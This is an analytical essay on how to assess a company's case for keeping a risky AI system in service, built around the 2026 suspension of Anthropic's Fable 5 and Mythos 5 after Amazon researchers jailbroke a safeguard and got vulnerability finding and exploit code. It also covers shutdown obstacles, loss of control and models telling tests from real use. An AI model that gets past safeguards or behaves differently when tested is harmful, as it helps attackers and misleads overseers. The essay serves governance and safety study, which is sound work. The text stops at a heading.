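# Keeping a risky AI system running: the arguments for it and how they are assessed

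## What it means to keep a risky AI system running

An AI system can turn out to be more dangerous than its makers thought when they started selling it. Suppose a company runs a language model in several data centres and sells access to it. Thousands of customers have built it into their work, including a hospital group that uses it to sort referrals and an electricity company that uses it to watch for intruders on its network. Testers then show that an outsider can get the model to help with serious cyberattacks. A regulator asks the company to switch it off. The company replies that it can't, because too many people depend on it.

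*Continued operation* means leaving a system in service after someone with standing, such as a regulator or the developer's own safety staff, has judged it risky. The company's stated case for doing so is its *justification for continued operation*. That case may be good. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) accept in *Deployment corrections*, a plan for responding to incidents with advanced models, that in some industries a shutdown could itself cause deaths. But a company would probably make much the same case for any product that earned it a lot of money, so somebody has to check whether the justification is sound.

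Something close to this happened in June 2026. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from both models, after researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way of prompting it past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. Anthropic objected that a narrow finding was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after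 sweeping U.S. order* (2026), but it never claimed that it was unable to stop.

### Who can stop what

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, which are set during training. To run the model, a computer loads the weights onto specialised chips and passes each user's request through them. *Deployment* means putting the model into service so that people or other programs can send it requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, so it matters a great deal where the copies are.

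The *developer* trains the model and normally keeps the weights. It can block users, remove features or close the service. The *host* is the company whose computers run the model. Data centres cost so much to build that developers often rent them, so *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats hosts as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. A host can stop serving the model or, in the extreme, cut the power to the machines that run it. One firm may be both developer and host, or the roles may be split among several. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it reopened its own products first and said that access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds would follow.

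A *customer* can stop only its own use, though a large customer's use can be extensive. The US Department of Defense has been removing Claude from its systems since early 2026, and it forbids contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for the department. A federal appeals court upheld its power to do so in September by two votes to one (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Under that ruling, other federal agencies may keep using Claude. A *government* acting as regulator can stop everyone's use at once, but it usually needs someone else to switch the system off. In June, for example, Anthropic closed the service after the Commerce Department sent it a letter.

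So anyone who says an AI system "can't be stopped" needs to specify who can't stop it. Anthropic told the same appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, it has no view of them and no kill switch, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company had an interest in saying so, because the Pentagon was accusing it of meddling in military operations. If the statement is accurate, the developer can't stop the models in that setting, but the customer can stop using them at any time. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their plan because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable.

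### Running, releasing and training

Operating an AI system is different from training or releasing one. A developer that halts a training run loses time and the money it has spent on chips, and one that delays a release leaves the public without something it did not have before. These can be real losses, but only shutting down a running system takes away a service people have already arranged their work around.

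It also takes time for other products to come to rely on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that not many products relied on either model by then. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once it is built into many other products.

Fable 5 was only three days old when Anthropic suspended it. The order did not affect the company's other models, according to the statement quoted by Willison (2026), so customers could presumably go back to whatever they had used the week before. The figure of hundreds of millions of people measures reach and does not show how many of them would have come to harm. Anthropic also warned that the government's standard, if applied to every company, would essentially halt new deployments across the industry.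 That might well be true, and it would be a serious objection to the standard, but it concerns new releases and does not show that anybody depended on Fable 5.

### Degrees of stopping

*Shutdown* is the general term for taking a system out of service. Restriction is a milder step that keeps the system running, but for fewer users, at a lower rate, without some features, or with some uses forbidden. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes restrictions and shutdown as points on a spectrum, which a developer can combine.

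O'Brien and colleagues give an invented example in which users of a model discover that a higher limit on prompts per hour lets them build autonomous agents, and some of these agents turn up in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy firms. In a second example, attackers are bypassing a model's filters faster than the developer can repair them. The developer considers keeping the service open only for approved customers, but closes it to everyone because the attackers could break into the approved accounts.

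*Suspension* is a reversible stop. The weights stay intact and the developer can restore the service, perhaps only after an independent review. Fable 5 was suspended until July 1 and returned with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests. *Withdrawal* is removal from service with no planned return. The developer may also have to withdraw earlier versions if nobody knows whether they share the fault.

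Deleting the weights is the most drastic option. It affects customers in the same way as withdrawal, but the developer can no longer reverse the decision, and no one can steal the weights from it. Deletion also destroys material that investigators may want, and it does not remove copies held by others.

These differences affect what an operator has to show. A hospital's needs may be an excellent reason to keep the hospital connected but are a poor reason to keep the model open to anonymous users. An operator who argues only against total shutdown has given no reason to reject milder measures. Those measures do need preparation. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but it became a worldwide suspension because Anthropic could not tell which users it covered.

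### Why "just unplug it" is incomplete

Officials at the British Foreign Office asked Oly Sourbut whether people could just unplug AI if it became too dangerous. His answer, in *Can't we just unplug it?*, lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off. He sets aside the question of whether an AI system might acquire a motive to resist.

- Rapidity. The system gains power faster than anyone can react, as a flash flood does.
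- Imperceptibility. People fail to notice the growth in power, or they see the power and miss the harm it is doing.
- Robustness. The system has spare parts and backups, so that cutting one supply leaves the rest running. Engineers build this in on purpose, because customers want services that stay up.
- Dependence. Other valuable things rest on the system, as they do on large banks and telephone networks, and removing it would damage them.
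- Defence. The system, or the organisation around it, can hit back or deter an attempt to disable it. Sourbut counts lawyers and public relations here as well as weapons.
- Expansionism. The system copies itself or grows, like an invasive species, and this tends to bring the other properties with it.

Sourbut thinks any one of these can be enough. Five of them describe people who cannot stop the system, or cannot stop it in time. The exception is dependence, where the people in charge can shut the system down but are reluctant to, because other things would shut down with it.

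Sourbut gives two reasons why dependence is such an effective obstacle. The collateral damage makes stopping less attractive, and it falls on particular people, who then have a motive to resist. He therefore asks who the "we" is in "can't we just unplug it". A regulator, a developer living on subscriptions and a nurse with a full waiting room may all agree that the model is risky and still disagree about whether to turn it off. He expected dependence to be the first of the six obstacles to cause trouble in practice, with emotional attachment to AI systems perhaps mattering as much as economic need.

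"We are unable to stop it" and "we would lose too much by stopping it" are therefore different claims that need different evidence. The first is about engineering. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems confined to data centres as fairly straightforward technically. The paper leaves open whether it is feasible at all to shut down a system that has spread across personal computers, and its suggestions for further research include turning off parts of the electrical grid. The official European definition of loss of control, quoted by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, also depends on whether humans have lost the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

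The second claim is the subject here. The company in the opening example said it "can't" shut its system down, but it knows where the machines are and has the passwords. It meant that shutting the system down would cause too much loss. The next questions are how great that loss would be and who would bear it. Over time, the two claims can become harder to tell apart. Barrett and colleagues record a distinction between active loss of control, where the system undermines its overseers, and passive loss, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. A hospital that dismisses the staff who used to sort referrals by hand can still switch its system off, but doing so will get harder every year.

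### The five claims, and who should prove them

A justification for continued operation contains five claims: the system does a certain job (function), particular people would suffer if it stopped (dependence), the danger of leaving it on is small enough to accept (risk), nothing else could do the job adequately in time (alternatives), and the system needs to stay on for a stated period (duration).

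Real justifications are seldom complete or in this order. After the June order, leaders from Nvidia, Adobe and other companies signed a letter asking Washington to lift the controls. According to The Daily Upside's *Anthropic Fights to Bring Most Powerful AI Models Back Online*, the signatories argued that programmers count on the models to defend against attacks from rival AI systems, and that the models are not unique in their ability to find security flaws. The first point covers function and dependence. The second is about *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds to what would exist without it, given the other systems available. But the second point also weakens their case on alternatives, because if other models find the same flaws, defenders can use those models too. Their case could still hold if someone showed that another model can match Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report and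 still be worse at defensive work in general.

Each claim in an argument for leaving a system on needs its own support. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on the same standard for arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe, since evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole chain. For example, someone who shows that a hospital uses a model every day still has to show that patients would suffer without it.

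If the evidence leaves a question open, the side with the burden of proof loses. In an emergency, most questions are still open, so who bears the burden can decide the outcome.

Whoever uses the system should bear the burden of showing what function it serves, and this will often be the customer. A developer may not know what its model does inside a customer's network; Anthropic says it cannot see into the Pentagon's. The argument for excusing customers is that some need secrecy. An army will not publish a list of the tasks it gives a model, but it could give the list to an official with security clearance.

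Customers who claim to depend on the system should also have to prove it, because they have the staffing records and know what happened during the last outage, and a regulator does not. But nobody can assemble such evidence in 90 minutes, and a rule that treats silence as proof that a customer does not depend on the system would punish the hospital for the government's haste. Critical customers should therefore make their case before anything goes wrong, as the approved customers in O'Brien's first example had done. If they had the chance and did not take it, it is fair to leave the burden of proof with them.

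The main dispute is about risk. Anthropic has a strong argument on fairness, because the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and a company cannot rebut an allegation it has not seen. The company's later tests also support its case. Less capable models, including an older Anthropic model and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. All eight other models that Anthropic tested on the one working exploit could reproduce it. These are Anthropic's own results, although the company adds that government testers examined its safeguards and thought them extremely strong.

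The argument for the government is that the developer holds most of the evidence. It has the weights, the usage logs and the staff who built the safeguards, while outsiders see only the outputs they can get from the product. Those comparisons took place during the two weeks after the suspension. If the government had needed to prove the danger first, the model would have stayed available throughout, which would have been harmless if Anthropic was right and possibly very harmful if it was wrong. The appeals court in the Pentagon case accepted something well short of proof, namely that the department ["reasonably feared"](#) manipulation of the model.

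ETV Bharat takes that phrase from the majority opinion. The phrase applies only partly here, because a government needs a stronger reason to take a product away from everyone than a customer needs to choose its suppliers.

One workable way to divide the burden of proof is for whoever wants the system stopped to present a specific finding with evidence, and for the developer then to show that the remaining risk is tolerable. The first step should be easier for a short suspension than for a withdrawal. There is still no agreement on how serious a finding has to be. Anthropic says that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how little effort it needs and how easily people can find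 it.

A *fallback* is whatever does the work when the system is off, whether that is an older model, another supplier's model, ordinary software or people. The operator would have difficulty showing that no fallback exists, and it has no wish to look for a competitor's product. The regulator can reasonably name a candidate, and the customer should then have to show why it would fail or how long the change would take, because only the customer can try it on the actual work. This gives customers an incentive to try half-heartedly, which is a reason to have someone else watch the trial.

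The responsibility for saying how long the system will keep running should fall almost entirely on the operator, because it is asking for an exception, and an exception without an end date becomes the norm. Operators may reasonably not know how long a repair or replacement will take, but they can propose a date and come back with evidence if they miss it. When the government suspends a system, it has a similar duty to say what would end the suspension. Otherwise the developer has nothing to work towards, and the suspension can turn into a withdrawal without anyone having argued for one.

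## Establishing the risk of leaving the system on

In the opening example, testers got a company's model to help with serious cyberattacks. A regulator can't yet weigh that finding against a hospital's need for the model, because nobody has estimated how many attacks would follow if the model stayed on, or how many of those would happen even if it were shut down.

### From a finding to a claim

*CENTRY* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period. An assessor multiplies the probability p(ω) of each possible outcome ω by the harm h(ω) it would do, then adds up the results, so R = Σ p(ω) × h(ω). The total means little without the period, because a one-in-ten chance of a major attack is far more serious if it applies to the next week than if it covers the next thirty years.

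The risk also depends on the setting in which a model is used. Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Mythos 5 different safeguards and different users, so the same underlying model was more dangerous in one setting than in the other.

Analysts can't list every possible outcome, so they pick scenarios. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds each scenario from an attacker, a target and a route. In one, criminals break into a small company through its internet-facing software, then demand money both to unlock the company's files and to refrain from publishing them. The paper estimates the risk if attackers got no significant help from AI, and again if every attacker used AI fully. The difference is the risk AI adds. For the estimate without AI, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies heavily on historical frequencies, incident reports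 and past cases. At least one specialist reviews each scenario in full.

With invented figures, the finding in the opening example might become the claim that, over the next six months, criminals using the model will extort money from 40 more small firms than they would if no AI could help them. The testers' transcripts are evidence of how the model would help, and police and insurance records are evidence of how much extortion would happen without AI. The figure of 40 will rest largely on expert judgement, so the assessor should give a range and explain what would change it. The company can dispute a particular part of this claim, which it couldn't do with "this model is dangerous".

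The regulator still has to work out how much of the harm a shutdown would prevent. If attackers could carry out 30 of the 40 attacks with other models, shutting this one down would prevent ten. If a gang already has a stolen copy of the weights, a shutdown may prevent none of that gang's attacks. A six-week suspension prevents only the attacks that would have happened in those six weeks, unless the developer uses the time to repair the fault.

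### Marginal risk

The 40 and the ten are both marginal risks, measured from different baselines, and an operator who wants to keep a system on will naturally prefer the lower figure. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a world without modern AI systems the "pre-AI" baseline, and a world that already contains the most risk-enabling models available the "post-AI" baseline. Its review of developers' safety policies found them inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, lists other possible baselines, such as human performance or the company's own previous model.

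Ten is also the right figure for judging what a single shutdown would achieve. A regulator who cuts off a hospital expecting to prevent 40 attacks, but prevents only ten, has made a bad trade-off. GovAI considers the focus on marginal risk sensible in general.

Marginal risk becomes a problem when it is used to decide whether a developer has to stop. In a LessWrong discussion titled *marginal risk is bs*, one participant argues that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least a tenth of the total. A reply gives the example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If one closes, the chance is still 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Each developer can therefore truthfully claim that closing it would remove only about three percentage points, although closing all three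 would remove 99. If each developer's chance is 1%, the total is just under 3% and closing one would remove about a third of it, so the argument helps operators most when the danger is greatest.

This problem grows with each release. If each new model is only 5% riskier than the best one already on sale, no single release looks like a big step, but the risk roughly doubles after 14 of them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily let the overall risk grow exponentially, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares the process to boiling a frog. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. That helps, but it doesn't settle which baseline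 to use. The same paper also warns that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

GovAI found that some companies' safety frameworks already include this reasoning, letting a developer lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve developers, found that several measure risk relative to competitors and warned that developers' standards could weaken together.

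A regulator can deal with much of this by asking for both the post-AI figure, which shows what stopping one system would do, and the pre-AI figure, which shows whether systems of this kind are acceptable. If they aren't, evidence that four models are equally dangerous is a reason to act on all four. An operator should be able to count a rival's model as part of the background only if someone has judged that model tolerable too. Any claim that rivals would carry on if the operator stopped needs its own evidence. The comparison hardly works for some dangers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes, for example, that scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system have no baseline.

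### What a safety case has to show once a system is running

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers usually make their safety arguments before release. In the policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) studied, developers must add protections when a system reaches certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. When a finding casts doubt on the protections of a system already in service, the question becomes how much risk remains with those protections in place, which is called the *residual risk*.

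The developer therefore has to start by identifying which claim the finding disproved, for example "the filter stops requests for attack code", and checking what else in the argument relied on it. Blocking the exact prompt that the testers used is a start, but the developer can rely on the claim again only after people who didn't build the repair have tried to get around it and failed.

The evidence must also concern the system as it runs today, including its current filters, users and connected tools. A test from before the launch may have covered a different setup. Even a recent test can mislead, because leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The framework adds that comparing a model with others at release doesn't settle how much harm may come later. It covers models with downloadable weights,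 whose users can strip out safeguards by further training, but attackers improve their methods against hosted models too.

A running system's record of use is evidence that an unreleased system can't provide. A developer may point out that nothing bad has happened in a month, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether anybody would have noticed. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no misuse, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000 (the rule of thumb is three divided by the sample size). On a service with ten million conversations a day, there could still be up to 10,000 bad ones every day, even if the reviewers recognise misuse whenever they see it. Random sampling alone is therefore rarely enough, and the developer also needs monitoring aimed at the particular harm. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive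 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes one preparation for this, a requirement that the company keep customers' Fable data for 30 days, at some commercial cost, so that it can investigate jailbreaks.

Finally, the case has to cover the possibility that it is wrong. It should name the observations that would lead to the system being shut down and the person who would act on them. Most of the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development and leave unclear who makes the final decision, so a regulator could not hold anyone to those steps.

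A case can succeed for one setting and fail for another. The company in the opening example might show that the hospital's referral tool is safe because a few known staff use it for one task. It might still have no adequate case for anonymous users. The company can't assemble these cases in an afternoon, so it needs to keep them up to date while nothing is wrong.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

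The American government and Anthropic had no agreed safety case to refer to when they argued about a running system. Relations were already poor. In April Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to 12 American partners, later adding about 40 more, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the administration then approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and learned afterwards that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

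Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. The company said that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. It also predicted that someone would eventually find one.

Within days, researchers at Amazon got around a safeguard. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told the company. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy told Bessent he was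 worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers.

The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. The Commerce Secretary's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and required a licence before any foreign national could use them. Access continued for another four and a half hours. Willison had set a script to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it replied normally until just before 9:58 pm. At 9:59 the request failed with an error message directing him to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Herrera and Nolan place the 90-minute deadline before the letter, which would explain why the models stayed available for much more than 90 minutes after the letter arrived.

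The government has given reasons for the order but little technical evidence. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which drew on a copy of the letter, reports that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary.

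David Sacks, a White House adviser, later wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). According to IAPP, unnamed officials told Politico that they felt they had "proof" and that the controls were a last resort. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking described Anthropic's first response as a flat no, while a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. The two sides also disagree about whether the government explicitly approved the launch. Anthropic says it did, but in *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, The Decoder understood officials to be accusing the company of going ahead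 without explicit approval.

The government may have had a further motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. If so, the government had a much stronger case than the Amazon report alone provided. But nobody has published evidence for the suspicion, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it with them.

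Engineers from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available again on July 1.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic objected that the Amazon finding was narrow. It classes the finding as a minor jailbreak, one that unlocks only requests that the filters block as a precaution. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a particular dangerous ability, and from universal ones.

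One outsider, Katie Moussouris, has checked this against the report itself. She runs a security firm and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She read the report at Anthropic's request and told a journalist that the company wasn't paying her (Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. She considers what Fable 5 did with this code ordinary defensive work and denies that it was a bypass. Anthropic mentions code that demonstrates an exploit, while she describes scripts that test whether a repair has worked. These may be the same scripts, since a program that shows a flaw is still open can serve either purpose.

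Many other experts sided with Anthropic. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that by June 14 more than 80 had signed the letter asking Washington to lift the controls, and that the letter called the models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Their opinion of the models deserves weight because they know the field, but Moussouris notes that her colleagues had not read the report. The public has only Anthropic's and Moussouris's accounts of what Amazon found.

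Anthropic's second main objection was that other models could do the same. The comparisons it ran during the suspension are a good test of whether Amazon's results required Fable 5, but a poor one of how far the same bypass could go, because a task that all eight other models can do doesn't reveal which model is the most capable. Some of the flaws were also public, so they may have been in the models' training data.

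A better test would check whether Fable 5, with the bypass, can find flaws that Mythos 5 can find and older models can't. If it can't, the safeguards still block the abilities that matter. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and Moussouris's account fits that. On the other side, Nolan relates that an official told Axios that other models on the market don't pose the same risk because they don't exceed Mythos's level of capability. On that view, even a minor failure of the safeguards deserves attention because of the abilities they are meant to block. This is a reasonable argument for testing the bypass urgently, but to justify keeping the model off for weeks, the government would have needed results showing that the bypass could expose something more dangerous.

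The comparison with other models is also an argument from marginal risk. Anthropic claimed on June 12 that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already in use. Danny Jenkins, who heads the security company ThreatLocker and opposed the controls, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. His demonstration supports Anthropic's claim that stopping Fable 5 would have achieved little, but it also raises concern about the models still on sale.

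Anthropic has since published its draft standard for rating jailbreaks from 0 ("informational") to 4 (critical). Assessors score a finding on each of the four criteria and add the scores. Anthropic has not published a score for the Amazon finding, but the public accounts suggest roughly the following.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The reported bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Takes an attacker far beyond existing tools | Zero, if Anthropic's tests are right |
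| Breadth | Works for many targets and kinds of attack | Fairly low: several flaws, but only one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs little effort or skill to turn into an attack | Middling: simple to prompt, but then several manual steps by the account from Luta Security |
| Discoverability | Is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | High: it was simple, and the press described it within days |

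Under Anthropic's proposed rules, if the finding scores zero for capability gain, its total is 0, however easy it was to discover. If it scores even a small gain, the other criteria also count. Assessors could then raise the total, but not lower it, for reasons such as the lack of a near-term fix. That reason would apply if Moussouris is right that the behaviour cannot "meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders.

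The score therefore depends almost entirely on the baseline for capability gain, which the draft sets as the tools available on the day of the assessment, including other AI models. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then would have been severe, but one that lets a model find it today scores zero because every scanner detects it. This baseline is sensible for deciding which reports an engineer should read first. As a test of whether a model should stay in service, it has the weakness of any post-AI baseline, because the same behaviour scores lower each time a competitor releases something comparable.

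Anthropic drafted the scale with its partners after losing its newest product for almost three weeks, and that episode would probably get the lowest possible rating. That rating may well be correct, but someone other than the developer should do the scoring. Anthropic has opened a channel through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls this channel markedly more transparent than usual but narrow, and notes that it doesn't pay the researchers.

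### The repair

The filter that Anthropic added before restoring Fable 5 is a *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says what gets past the classifier may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% that Anthropic reports is less protection on its own than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts. The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts aren't independent and a hundred suspicious requests should alert the people monitoring the service. But a safety case that relied on this would need evidence for the monitoring as well as the classifier.

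Anthropic cites praise from government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, who examined both the old and the new safeguards. Their verdict would be the most valuable independent evidence in this case, but it comes in Anthropic's words. Lutnick wrote only that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

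The repair is in tension with the company's first position. If the bypass gave access only to harmless defensive work, blocking it added little safety and led to extra refusals, which some users soon complained about, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. If the behaviour was worth blocking, the government had a stronger case than Anthropic acknowledged on June 12. Perhaps the classifier was a condition of getting the model back.

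In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a commentary on the affair, Zvi calls the finding less than trivial but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. He argues that a government that asserts an emergency should get some deference at first, and should then have to defend its actual claims. That seems right for a stop of a few days, but it gives less support for continuing the stop in the weeks that followed, when both sides had the report and could test it.

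### The wider standard, and the users

Anthropic warned that the government's standard would halt new deployments. That follows if every current model has such weaknesses, as both Anthropic and The Decoder's article claim. But the government never applied that standard to everyone. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, OpenAI showed its GPT-5.6 models to officials in advance and released them widely in July. Fable 5 itself came back with a filter that still misses some attempts, so by the end officials weren't insisting on perfection. The warning was a fair criticism of an unwritten rule, but it wasn't evidence that Fable 5 was safe.

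Anthropic's other objection stressed the model's reach, but that reach also adds to the risk, because a flaw in a widely available model is available to more attackers. Reach is also weak evidence that organisations depended on the model, since few could have dismissed staff or retired older software within three days of the launch.

The suspension did disrupt some customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, notes that some programs switch to the newest model automatically, and that a company may have to check its contracts and validation rules before moving work to another model. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The MP Al Carns said that British hospitals had been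 using Fable 5, but Nolan's report of his remarks doesn't mention what they used it for or whether any patient was worse off without it.

The organisations defending networks with Mythos 5 had a better claim. Some had been working with its predecessor since April, and a security consultant quoted by Zvi said many were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She also called this an early window of experimentation, which suggests most did not yet rely on it. Still, the government began relaxing the order on June 26, first for organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

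## Testing the claim that essential services depend on the system

Regulators will find it hardest to refuse customers that run essential services, such as hospitals and power companies. The argument for leaving an AI system on for them has four premises: an essential service uses the system, the service would fail without it, nothing can replace the system in time, and the failure would be worse than the risk of leaving the system on. If all four are true, the system should stay on, at least for that service and until a replacement is ready.

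The first premise is usually the easiest to establish, but it proves little on its own. Most of the checking therefore concerns the second and third premises. Assessors need the resulting estimate of the harm from stopping the system before they can judge the fourth.

### An argument from 1976

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that once people have built a computer into all the vital parts of an organisation, they can't remove it without crippling the whole. He admitted that this was almost a tautology, but thought it worth stating because it reminds people that installing a computer can be an irreversible commitment.

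Weizenbaum argued that post-war America could have survived without computers, rejecting the claim that they had arrived just in time to handle work that had become too much for clerks. Government and business adopted computers so eagerly that they became essential, but only to a society they had helped to shape. Without them, some institutions would have had to reorganise, and he thought that might have been better.

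His history is a reason to be careful about what counts as the essential service, because a job often expands to match what the machine doing it can do, though this doesn't help a hospital that would lose its referral system tonight.

Recent writers on AI risk use the same observation as a warning. Sourbut lists dependence among the obstacles to unplugging AI. Sienicki and Sienicki list human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. They also describe how people could be permanently disempowered without a sudden disaster, by delegating more and more decisions until they have no realistic way to take them back. They add that delegation alone doesn't lead to this if people keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

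An operator who argues that essential services depend on its system concedes much of the critics' case. A hospital that can't work without one company's model was vulnerable before anyone found the model risky, because the model could have failed at any time for ordinary reasons. Proof of extreme dependence may justify leaving the system on for now, but it also shows that somebody has to fix the dependence.

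### Five steps

An assessor can test the claim in five steps, each of which uses the answer to the one before.

1. Name the function. "We use Claude" doesn't name one, but "someone sorts each referral by urgency" does. The description should leave out AI, or else only an AI system could fit it.
2. Find the *impact tolerance*, the longest interruption the service can bear before the harm becomes unacceptable. The organisation should choose it by thinking about patients or customers, before it knows how long a replacement would take. Otherwise it can pick whatever figure suits its case.
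3. List the fallbacks. Postponing some of the work counts as one.
4. Measure the *switching time*, which is how long it takes to move the work to a fallback. The assessor also needs to know how much of the work the fallback can carry, and for how long.
5. Demand proof, from a drill or from a past outage.

An essential service depends on the system if every fallback either takes longer to start than the service can go without the system, or handles too little of the work once running.

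The answer also depends on whether the customer needs one particular model, its supplier, or just some AI system. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, its older models stayed available, so a customer had to show that Opus 4.8 couldn't do the job. An order against Anthropic itself would have removed Opus 4.8 too, and the customer would then have had to show that OpenAI's and Google's models couldn't do the job either. If a regulator found the same dangerous fault in every leading model, customers would have to fall back on ordinary software and people. Operators tend to offer evidence of one kind of dependence as if it proved the others. For example, a hospital that no longer has staff who can sort referrals by hand may still be able to change models in an afternoon.

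### How financial regulators do it

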